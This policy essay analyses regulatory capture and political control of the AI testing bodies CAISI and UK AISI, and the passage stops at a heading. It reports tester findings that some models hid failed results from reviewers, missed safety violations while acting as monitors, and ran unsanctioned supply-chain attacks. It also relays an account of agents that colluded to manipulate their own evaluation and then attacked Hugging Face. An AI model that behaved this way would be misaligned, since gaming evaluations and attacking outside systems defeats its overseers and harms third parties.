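If developers skewed the tests in their favour, the public would bear the risk, and some political scientists of the 1950s would have expected the public to fight back. David Truman wrote of "potential groups", people with a shared interest who had not yet organised. He thought that if a lobby asked for too much, the people it hurt would form their own, and that fear of this kept existing lobbies reasonable. In 1908, Arthur Bentley had given the example of a town where the owners of a few heavy wagons were wrecking the roads. He thought the taxpayers were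 "bound to win" in the end and make the owners fit wider tires, even if many taxpayers never heard of the dispute.

The economist Mancur Olson rejected this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that if the town gets better roads, a taxpayer will enjoy them whether or not she campaigned for them, and her campaigning will hardly affect the outcome, so she and her neighbours have good reason to stay at home. But the wagon owners each have a lot at stake, and there are few enough of them to notice who isn't helping. Olson also thought the historical evidence contradicted Truman. If suffering produced organisations, the big British unions should have appeared during the Industrial Revolution, but they came in the calmer years after 1850. He admitted that British law had banned unions for part of the earlier period, which weakens the example.

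Suppose, to use invented numbers, that rigorous testing is worth $1 a year to each of 200 million adults, and lenient testing is worth $20 million a year to each of five developers. The public would lose twice as much from lenient testing as the developers would gain. Yet few people will give up an afternoon for a dollar, while each developer can afford a team of lobbyists. CAISI has agreements with just five developers, the kind of small group that Olson argued can organise easily. The weak point in this example is the $1 figure, because someone who thinks an untested model could kill their family has much more at stake and may well organise.

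George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, built on Olson's point that compact groups of producers organise better than consumers (ProMarket, 2021). In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he concluded that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but the idea has been linked with him ever since.

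Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, barriers against new competitors, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. He thought barriers were usually worth more than cash, since new companies would enter the industry to share the cash. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, hadn't let in any new trunk lines since 1938.

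He also ran a statistical test, using the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances, so railroads had most reason to want strict limits where their average haul was short. Limits were stricter in those states, and looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. For four-wheeled trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits between states. The railroad result supports Stigler, but a government that was simply protecting its roads would also have set looser limits where the roads were good.

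The theory doesn't fit AI testing well. Everything on Stigler's list depends on the state's power to coerce, and a testing body has none. CAISI can't fix the price of a chatbot or stop a start-up from releasing one. It comes closest on substitutes, because it evaluates Chinese models that compete with American ones, and a damning report on DeepSeek could help OpenAI win customers. But any administration would have its own reasons for publishing such a report, so the benefit to OpenAI wouldn't show that OpenAI had arranged it. CAISI also drafts voluntary standards. If Congress later made them compulsory, they might become a barrier to entry, since large developers could meet them more easily than small ones.

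It is also unclear whether developers want such barriers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulation that keeps out competitors, and that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups. Doctors, lawyers, universities, banks and media companies all have something to fear from AI, and these groups are concentrated and have money. If they organised against the developers, Olson's logic would no longer favour only the developers.

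Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks the biggest companies would win anyway. Applying Olson and Stigler to AI, he argues that the benefits of a badly designed rule go to a few companies while the costs are spread over everyone else, and that officials who lack expertise have to get it from the industry. He concludes that legislators should mostly leave AI to existing law. The Ada Lovelace Institute shares his fear of industry influence but wants testers to have more legal power.

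Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. But a fiftieth-anniversary critique in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. The history of the railroads supports this criticism, because their federal regulator refused their requests for years before it became their ally.

### How the railroads won over their regulator

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to stop railroads from abusing their monopolies. In *The Marasmus of the ICC*, Huntington (1952) tried to explain how the commission came to depend on the railroads. Marasmus is a wasting of the body, and Huntington thought agencies could waste away too. He argued that an agency needs more political support than opposition to keep its powers, budget and independence, so it has to find new supporters when its old ones lose strength.

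The commission's first supporters were farmers and the businesses that shipped goods by rail. In 1906, with President Theodore Roosevelt's help, they won it the power to set maximum rates. When the railroads asked for a general rate increase in 1911, the commission refused, and for several years after that it rejected their requests or granted only a small part of them.

After the First World War this support faded. The commission had ended the worst abuses, so shippers had less reason to care about it. Farmers lost influence as people moved to the cities, and Presidents Harding and Coolidge were reluctant to restrict business. Congress had also given the commission new duties that it could carry out only with the railroads' cooperation, and the railroads had decided they could tolerate regulation. The commission turned to them for support because, as Huntington saw it, they were the strongest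 group still willing to give it.

The railroads praised the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in public, fought proposals to put it under a cabinet department and asked Congress to extend its authority to trucks and barges. In 1950 the president proposed similar reorganisations of six regulatory commissions, including the ICC. Railroad witnesses and their associates dominated the Senate hearings, and the Senate rejected the ICC's plan by 66 votes to 13. Huntington wrote that the railroads had saved the ICC from a fate that the other five suffered. But according to his own footnote, the Federal Communications Commission also escaped, because the Senate rejected its plan on the same afternoon by 50 votes to 23.

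Huntington tried to measure what the commission gave in return. He compared railroad freight rates with wholesale prices, setting both at 100 for 1913. Before the war they had moved roughly together. From 1924 to 1929 the commission kept freight rates at about 165, although wholesale prices had fallen to about 140. In 1945 freight rates stood at 173.8 and wholesale prices at 151.6. Huntington called the gap "the price of railroad support". Inflation had closed it by 1950, but he thought the commission had shown the same favouritism by raising rates so quickly to keep up.

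The freight rates are weaker evidence of capture than they look. A 1920 law required the commission to set rates that would give the railroads a fair return on their capital, so Congress was responsible for some of the increase. Writers sympathetic to the railroads also thought the pre-war commission had been too strict, and if they were right, the later rates were partly a correction. The trucking episode is stronger evidence. In 1932 the commission endorsed regulating truck rates, even though it reported that same year that almost nobody was asking for regulation to protect shippers and that the demand came chiefly from the railroads.

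CAISI's short history is similar in some ways. It lost its first political sponsor when the Biden administration left office, and OpenAI now supports a bigger budget for it. On Huntington's theory, the office would naturally lean towards the group that supports it.

The ICC's history also suggests that developers might want a tester to protect them from new laws, even though it can't give them higher prices. In the 1890s Richard Olney, a former railroad lawyer, predicted that the commission would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people" and protect the railroads from hasty and hostile laws. Similarly, when a legislator proposes that companies should need a licence to release a dangerous model, developers who take part in voluntary testing can reply that the government already tests their models. They can say this even if every test is honest, so they have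 a reason to support voluntary testing that doesn't depend on corrupting anyone.

Still, the ICC made decisions every year that were worth millions to the railroads, and CAISI makes no such decisions. By 1952 trucks, barges and airlines had taken much of the railroads' business, and most of these competitors distrusted the ICC. Huntington thought the railroads' support was now hurting the commission, and he recommended splitting it up and putting the pieces under the secretary of commerce. In *The ICC Re-Examined*, he later noted that a critic named Williams had attacked this remedy without defending the ICC itself. CAISI already answers to the secretary of commerce, so Huntington's remedy would change nothing there.

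### What a harsh finding would cost the tester

Critics mainly worry that a tester will go easy on a developer to keep access to its models. Whether that makes sense for the tester depends on how much the access is worth, how likely the tester is to lose it, and how far ahead the tester looks. A hypothetical example shows how these factors combine.

Suppose a tester has found something that a developer would strongly prefer to keep unpublished. Publishing it is worth B to the tester and the public combined. Access to the developer's models is worth A in each period of, say, six months. If the tester publishes, the developer will cut off access permanently with probability p. The tester gives the next period a weight of d relative to the present one, where d is between 0 and 1.

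If access ends, the tester loses A in the next period, which is worth d × A today. It loses A again in the period after that, worth d × d × A today, and so on indefinitely. These losses add up to d × A / (1 − d). Since they happen only with probability p, the tester does better by publishing only if

B > p × d × A / (1 − d).

Suppose B = 10, A = 4 and d = 0.9. Losing access for good would then be a loss of 36. If the tester thinks there is a 40% chance of this, its expected loss is 14.4, which is more than 10, so it stays quiet. If the chance is only 5%, the expected loss is 1.8, and it publishes. The tester would therefore withhold a finding worth two and a half periods of access even if it thought retaliation was unlikely, as long as it put the chance above about 28%.

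The tester need not be selfish. Access may be valuable mostly because it lets the tester find dangerous flaws in later models, so someone who cares about public safety could leave this finding unpublished in order to keep looking. Patience makes the problem worse. A less patient tester, with d at 0.5 instead of 0.9, loses only 4 by losing access and publishes even if the developer is certain to retaliate. An office that expects the government to close it next year has little reason to protect its access.

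A tester can also soften a finding instead of publishing it in full or staying silent. Suppose the softened version is worth 6 and carries a 5% risk, while the full version is worth 10 and carries a 20% risk. After subtracting the expected loss, the full version is worth 2.8 and the softened version 4.2. The tester would publish the full version if silence were the only alternative, but it does better by softening the report. Mild pressure may therefore lead testers to soften many reports but suppress very few.

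The result depends heavily on the loss of access being permanent. If the developer withheld access for only three periods, the tester's total loss would be about 9.8, and it should publish even if punishment were certain. The British loss of access in September 2026 lasted 17 days, but it followed a White House request, so it is weak evidence of how developers react to bad news. Neither Hatheway nor the Ada Lovelace Institute cites a case of a developer cutting off a tester because of a finding. The formula shows that fear of losing access could keep a tester from publishing, but nobody outside the testing bodies knows whether the real risk is closer to 40% or 5%.

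There is good reason to think it may be low, because developers lose something when they withdraw. CEPA reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5, UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before release. A developer that stops cooperating gives up this help and may later have to explain a disaster caused by a flaw that the testers would have caught. It also invites questions about what it is hiding, especially while its rivals still submit their models.

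But that example involves flaws that OpenAI could fix. UK AISI warned the company privately, so OpenAI would have benefited even if UK AISI had published nothing. If testers instead found a danger that nobody could fix before launch, the developer would have to delay the product or release it against a public warning. Developers can also get some of the same help elsewhere. Hatheway notes that OpenAI and Anthropic give early access to METR, a non-profit evaluator, and that METR receives computing credits from companies it works with. METR may not be able to replace testers with access to classified information, but it does make it easier for developers to stop working with a government tester. So the objection gives developers a strong reason to keep asking for private tests, but much less reason to put up with harsh public reports.

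### What AI policy experts said about capture

The argument so far rests on theory and on other industries. The most systematic evidence about AI comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), in which Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked people working on AI policy how companies were trying to influence it. They count a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so successful lobbying for a good policy doesn't count.

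They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with people who worked or had worked for Congress, five with academics and other researchers, and six with staff of American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation. The other four were with European and British policy experts. The researchers didn't approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. In each interview, they showed the interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

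| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence over university research | 10 |
| Information management: withholding facts or releasing flattering ones | 9 |
| Status: deference to executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture: influence over news coverage | 7 |

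Most of the interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured, though many worried about the amount of industry influence. Their fears also differed from Stigler's. Most worried that companies would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition. One of those three thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

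Agenda-setting, the channel they named most often, matters a great deal for testing because it includes helping to decide how to measure harm. A company that influences the choice of measure can look safe without hiding anything. One AI ethics researcher complained that companies treated demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main test of ethical AI, though it covered only a small part of the problem. A former congressional staffer said that companies liked to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The critic of a new bomber in Adams's account faced much the same difficulty.

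The study's interviewees also doubted that private auditors of AI systems were independent enough, and one pointed out that auditors and industry people were speaking at the same events. Others expected more staff to move between government and industry once there were rules to interpret, perhaps as many as in the defence sector.

The counts show in how many interviews people treated a channel as important, not how much influence passed through it. Seventeen interviews are enough to collect a range of views, but the sample wasn't random, and showing people a list of channels may have prompted some of their answers. The researchers left out the developers' current staff, which made it easier to hear criticism of the developers but harder to hear their side. The interviewees also disagreed about what the public interest was. They named 14 goals for AI regulation, though preventing harm came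 up in 15 of the 17 interviews. The researchers thought it premature to say that policy had been captured when people couldn't agree on what good policy would be.

The study provides very little evidence about the threat of a developer withholding access. Wei and colleagues left private threats out of their discussion because they considered them less relevant to the United States, and a developer's hint that it might withhold its next model would be such a threat. Also, the last interviews took place in February 2024, six months before the American institute signed its first testing agreements, so developers did not yet have any promised access to withdraw.

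## The case that close cooperation is not capture

Many people in AI policy see the testers' closeness to developers as a strength. They argue that a body that can't order companies to do anything should work alongside them, because it will learn more that way and has no power for them to exploit. The British government takes this view. The investment platform AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson as saying in September 2026 that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners".

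Two think tanks had set out much of the reasoning in autumn 2024. Araujo and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called the American, British and Japanese institutes' relationship with industry "productively close", but recorded the worry that it might affect the institutes' impartiality. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) went further and argued that UK AISI should not become a regulator. Academics, civil society groups and people from industry helped to produce that paper. Developers would prefer a tester without regulatory powers, so their support adds little to the argument.

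### Why keep testing apart from enforcement

Part of the case is that a testing body has nothing an industry would want to capture, and Stigler's theory does fit such a body poorly. But Araujo and colleagues list the institutes' three core functions as standards, research and cooperation. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), UK AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. A developer that shaped those standards would gain something valuable, so this argument weakens as the testers become more influential.

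A better argument is that developers will trust a tester with more information if it can't punish them. Suppose an engineer at a developer discovers that a new model will sometimes help a user grow a dangerous virus. If the government's tester can fine the company or block the launch, her email to the tester is evidence against her employer, and a company lawyer will want to read it first. The tester hears about the problem later and in less detail. If the tester can only advise, the engineer can ask it for help directly.

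American aviation has worked on this principle since 1976, with NASA collecting pilots' confidential reports of their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had tried to run such a system itself, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

The Tony Blair Institute wanted UK AISI to keep that kind of trust. Its paper compared UK AISI to NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which people respect for their technical skill, and warned that regulatory powers would undermine that respect. It also wanted a statute to give UK AISI operational freedom and limit political control. It cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning, a British body that became less effective because it never gained its planned independence. Two years later UK AISI has no regulatory powers, as the paper advised, but it is still a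 directorate of a government department.

According to the paper, there was also "a strong case for exploring industry contributions" to safety testing. If those contributions were financial, developers would have a second thing to withhold.

Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA without much risk to the public because the FAA still inspects the planes. The Tony Blair Institute assumed a similar division of roles for AI. It wanted large developers to have binding duties to manage and report risks, and UK AISI to pass relevant information to existing regulators. Britain has not imposed those duties, so when UK AISI advises a developer in private, no one can require the developer to follow the advice.

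There is a good case for separating testing from regulation, but it doesn't justify letting developers refuse a test. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, can't make rules for airlines, but it can subpoena evidence from them.

### What access has produced in Britain

Access lets testers see things that no customer can. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) checked whether the model would attack off-limits systems during a cybersecurity test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the testers turned off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that block such activity, to see what it would attempt without them.

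This kind of access has brought a fair number of benefits. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, which would include the GPT-5 flaws that OpenAI fixed. They also point to the spread of Inspect, the institute's evaluation framework, and to ten other countries that have set up similar organisations, often with British help. The institute has recruited top technical people although it pays less than the companies do, and they would probably be less keen to join if they couldn't work on unreleased models.

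Outsiders can check some of these achievements much more easily than others. UK AISI publishes the code of Inspect, so anyone can run it and judge whether it is any good. But outsiders can't tell from the quality of the software whether UK AISI would publish a finding that OpenAI disliked.

The flaws found before release are much harder to check. The count of dozens comes from the annual report of UK AISI's parent department. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a government minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release and used them to identify risks. A developer can confirm that it fixed a flaw, but it benefits from the story as much as the institute does. Outsiders can't count the flaws that both sides knew about and left in the model, or tell how many of the flaws the institute found would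 have been caught by the developer's own staff a week later. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, since it would be reckless to publish a working method for getting biological weapons advice out of a model.

Once a model is public, independent researchers can attack its safeguards and compare results. UK AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report drew on two years of testing. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, the report found that safeguards were improving, that every system tested was still open to some form of bypass, and that protection varied between companies. Independent researchers can test claims like these, but not the Zero Energy results. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says those results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as they would be for the public.

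### A letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, UK AISI's director and research director wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the government published the letter the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) told him that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models. Their main conclusion, quoted in *Burnham* (Self, 2026), was that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they called this highly uncertain. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

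They were particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, which the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, defines as the full automation of AI research. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months".

The letter also contains details about particular companies. The German blog ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) summarises several of them:

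- AI leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1% in February.
- About 30,000 AI agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flags roughly 100,000 of their transcripts, and people read about 50 of those.
- In July some 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found out when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

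No test of a finished product could have revealed how many transcripts Anthropic's staff read, which supports the argument that working closely with developers brings knowledge. The letter also counts against one version of the capture theory. Olney expected the railroads' regulator to come to protect them from hostile laws. A captured AI tester might likewise assure ministers that the risks were under control, but De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham nearly the opposite.

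Still, a general warning shows less independence than it seems to. No single developer loses customers over it, since it applies to its rivals too. Some developers have also been giving much the same warning. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces UK AISI back to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound implications for jobs and national security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on governments in September 2026 to "pace the frontier", as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter.

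The institute also had reasons to warn about AI. A prime minister who worries about AI is more likely to pay for testing, and the latest Budget had committed another £500 million to frontier testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. De Zoete and Burnikell probably believe everything in the letter, but they weren't defying anyone by publishing it, because Burnham had asked the institute to do so.

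UK AISI's findings about a named product are better evidence, because they reflect badly on its developer. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that UK AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hiding failed results from reviewers. When the testers had it check transcripts for safety violations, it missed 19% of the known ones, and 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the written reasoning of the model it was checking. It suspected that it was being tested in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests, according to ai-monitor.

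Not every alarming result is evidence that a tester is independent. In April 2026 UK AISI showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) describes the interest this aroused in other countries. The finding was a warning, but it also showed potential customers that Anthropic had built a very capable model, so a tester that wanted to please developers could publish many reports like it.

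The September report on GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of candour about a single product. It found that the model attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Many were supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes the model creating fake identities and pushing malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

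OpenAI evidently didn't end UK AISI's access over this finding. By 1 December UK AISI had published results for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had again tested without cyber safeguards. One case can't establish p, the chance in the earlier formula that a developer would end access after a harsh finding, but this one suggests that p is some way below 1. The finding may have been easier for OpenAI to accept than it looks, because the company had already published its own account of the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders have not yet seen UK AISI report a serious danger that a developer was still keeping quiet about.

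### If the tester has nobody behind it

A critic can accept all of this and still object that the trust that gives UK AISI access to information may also stop it from using that information. Because no regulator backs UK AISI, its main way of putting pressure on a developer is to tell the public what it has found. Developers are open with it partly because they expect it to do this sparingly.

Defenders of close cooperation can argue that a tester who doesn't work closely with developers will have much less to tell the public. If UK AISI had dealt with OpenAI only as a critic, it would have had the public version of GPT-6 Astra, with the filters on, and might never have seen the attacks. Its findings later became public under OpenAI's name, so cooperation doesn't always keep findings from the public.

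This is a convincing reply to anyone who wants the testers to break off contact, but a less convincing defence of cooperation that only the tester and the developer can observe.

### Ayres and Braithwaite's third party

In *Tripartism* (1991), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that the conditions that let a regulator and a company learn to cooperate also let capture grow. They started from the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory that can be adapted to AI testing with invented numbers.

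Suppose a developer can share information or hold it back, and a tester can give the developer time to fix flaws or publish everything at once. If both are trusting, each gets 3 points. If both are guarded, each gets 1. If only one is guarded, that one gets 4 and the other gets 0. Two parties who meet once will both be guarded, because each does better that way whatever the other does. If they expect to keep meeting, a party that betrays the other's trust gains 1 point now but gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, because both are then guarded. Cooperation is then the better choice for anyone who gives the next round more than a third of the weight of the present one.

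The same long relationship can also support a bargain that harms the public. The tester softens its reports, and in return the developer gives it earlier access and public praise. Suppose this is worth 4 to the developer and 3.5 to the tester, so that both prefer it to honest cooperation. They could never put it in a contract, but as in honest cooperation, each can rely on the other wanting to continue next year.

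Some obvious defences against capture would therefore also do harm. A government could rotate its testers so that they never got to know a developer's staff, or give them rules that left no room for judgement. Either would make quiet favours harder but would also destroy the familiarity that makes an engineer willing to ask for help.

Ayres and Braithwaite preferred to bring in a public-interest group, such as a consumer or environmental organisation. They proposed giving it all the information that the regulator has, a place in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. If, in the example, the group has a chance q of spotting a softened report, and exposure would reduce the tester's payoff by 2, the soft bargain is worth 3.5 − 2q to the tester. That is less than the 3 it gets from honest cooperation when q is above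 a quarter, so the group can make soft reports a bad choice for the tester even if it misses most of them.

The right to sue has no obvious use where there are no rules to enforce, but the information and the seat would both make sense for AI testing. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has announced anything like this. Even Parliament has had trouble arranging a meeting with UK AISI. In a September 2026 letter on the UK Parliament website, a committee complained that its July request to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce "went unconfirmed until this week". The institute then offered a date in the parliamentary recess. Busy diaries probably explain this, and the inquiry wasn't about testing, but outsiders with a seat wouldn't have needed to request a meeting.

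Sharing full information is the difficult part of the proposal. The files would include ways around the safeguards against biological weapons, and developers might share less if more people could read them. The government could vet a few people from outside government to read the complete reports, keep the dangerous details secret, and object in public if the published version left out something important. Britain already has a committee of parliamentarians that sees secret intelligence on roughly these terms.

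Developers have been somewhat willing to share secrets with outsiders. According to ai-monitor, METR used internal company data to estimate that AI's help has roughly doubled the rate at which models improve. But METR needs developers' goodwill as much as UK AISI does, so it might be under the same pressure to stay polite.

Ayres and Braithwaite foresaw that companies might capture the third party as well. They proposed that groups compete for the seat, so that a rival could replace one that had grown too close to the companies. That would be harder in AI testing, because few groups have the technical staff to follow an evaluation, and the vetting would exclude some of those.

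## The case that the executive, not the developers, controls the tester

Officials in the Trump administration made most of the decisions that changed CAISI's work in 2026. The centre lost one director after four days and the next after three months, it stopped publishing its reviews of models, and other agencies took over part of its job. Some of the administration's other moves on AI hurt the developers badly. On this reading, the main danger to CAISI is political control, and keeping the companies at arm's length would do nothing to prevent it. Both sides in the argument over close cooperation instead assume that the tester's relationship with the developer matters most.

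### From April to November 2026

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as CAISI's director on Monday 20 April and was out by Thursday. The Commerce Department said little about why. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. It had chosen Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. According to the Washington Post's anonymous sources, as summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), the White House pushed Burns out because officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic.

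Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Defence Secretary Hegseth had declared it a supply-chain risk. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, also citing the Post, reports that the White House acted once it realised where Burns had worked. None of these accounts mentions an objection to his time at OpenAI. The White House seems to have been keeping out one company it disliked rather than guarding the office against the industry as a whole.

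On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) explained in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The order gives the central task to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), rather than to CAISI. They are to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and set the threshold at which the order covers a model. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. CISA was also poorly equipped for the work. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, the administration had cut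 its staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials.

A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies. Some people in the administration thought the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing.

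On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (*CAISI Letter*, Senator Budd's office, 2026). He also praised the centre for showing the public how Chinese models compared with American ones. The letter had no visible effect. ABC News reports that Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and that the centre still wasn't publishing its research in November, although it did issue its draft guidance on uplift that month.

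The administration had also begun to decide which models companies could sell. On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, the two sides disagreed about a supposed security flaw, and Anthropic suspended the models for all customers to avoid problems in complying. Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

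Fall resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became CAISI's acting director. *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) notes that nobody gave a reason for Fall's departure. The resignation therefore isn't evidence for either political control or capture.

The June order had also called for a voluntary framework for government access to unreleased models. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time, but it wouldn't reveal the contents, which only participating companies will see. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework is supposed to cover confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure, and to settle which "trusted partners" get a model early. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August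 officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia.

These are the terms that outsiders most need to read. A nondisclosure clause, for instance, could determine whether a developer may stop the government from publishing a result. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations complaining of "secret, voluntary rules". *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

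Two weeks later, on 24 September, Politico reported that the administration had also tried to control Britain's access. Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Anthropic said at the time that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

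On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the change as a softer stance on international safety work. The 17 days are the time between the two newspaper reports, so the real interruption was probably longer, at least for Anthropic's models. The reversal allowed developers to share models with UK AISI again but didn't require them to. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the British government was by then preparing to call for international regulation of AI.

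On 8 November the Associated Press published the two former officials' account of the centre's informal reporting line to a White House office. Cairncross was replaced later that month, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 20 November in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*.

### The administration's reasons

Officials defended the secrecy mainly on security grounds. They feared that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and such people might learn from a detailed public report which model to use. Secrecy also makes the tests harder to cheat on. Under the June order, a high score brings a model under review, so a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them.

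These are good reasons to withhold some details, but they don't justify complete silence. UK AISI published its Zero Energy results without revealing a method of attack. The case for hiding the framework is even weaker, because the order classified the benchmarks but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone", which is a weak reason for withholding the framework.

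As for Britain, a senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared new models with partners. A government that discovers a dangerous ability in a new model can fairly patch its own hospitals and power stations first, but that justifies only a short delay. The official went further and said this had been the policy with every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the British minister's statement in June that UK AISI had Mythos and Fable before their release, unless the Americans had seen them first.

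Some people argue that working closely with the White House could help the centre by bringing it more prominence and perhaps more money, ABC News reports. They have a point, because companies can easily ignore a $10 million office inside a measurement laboratory. A tester with the president's backing would depend less on the companies' goodwill. It could ask for more time with a model or a version without safeguards, and a developer that refused would be defying the people who had just taken Fable 5 off the market.

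However, the AI centre would depend more on the president's staff, and an informal reporting line is a particularly bad arrangement. The 1983 law gave Congress an unedited copy of the Pentagon weapons tester's reports, but if a White House aide asked the AI centre to wait a month or drop a paragraph, nobody outside would know. The extra money has also not been secured.

### When the White House and the developers disagreed

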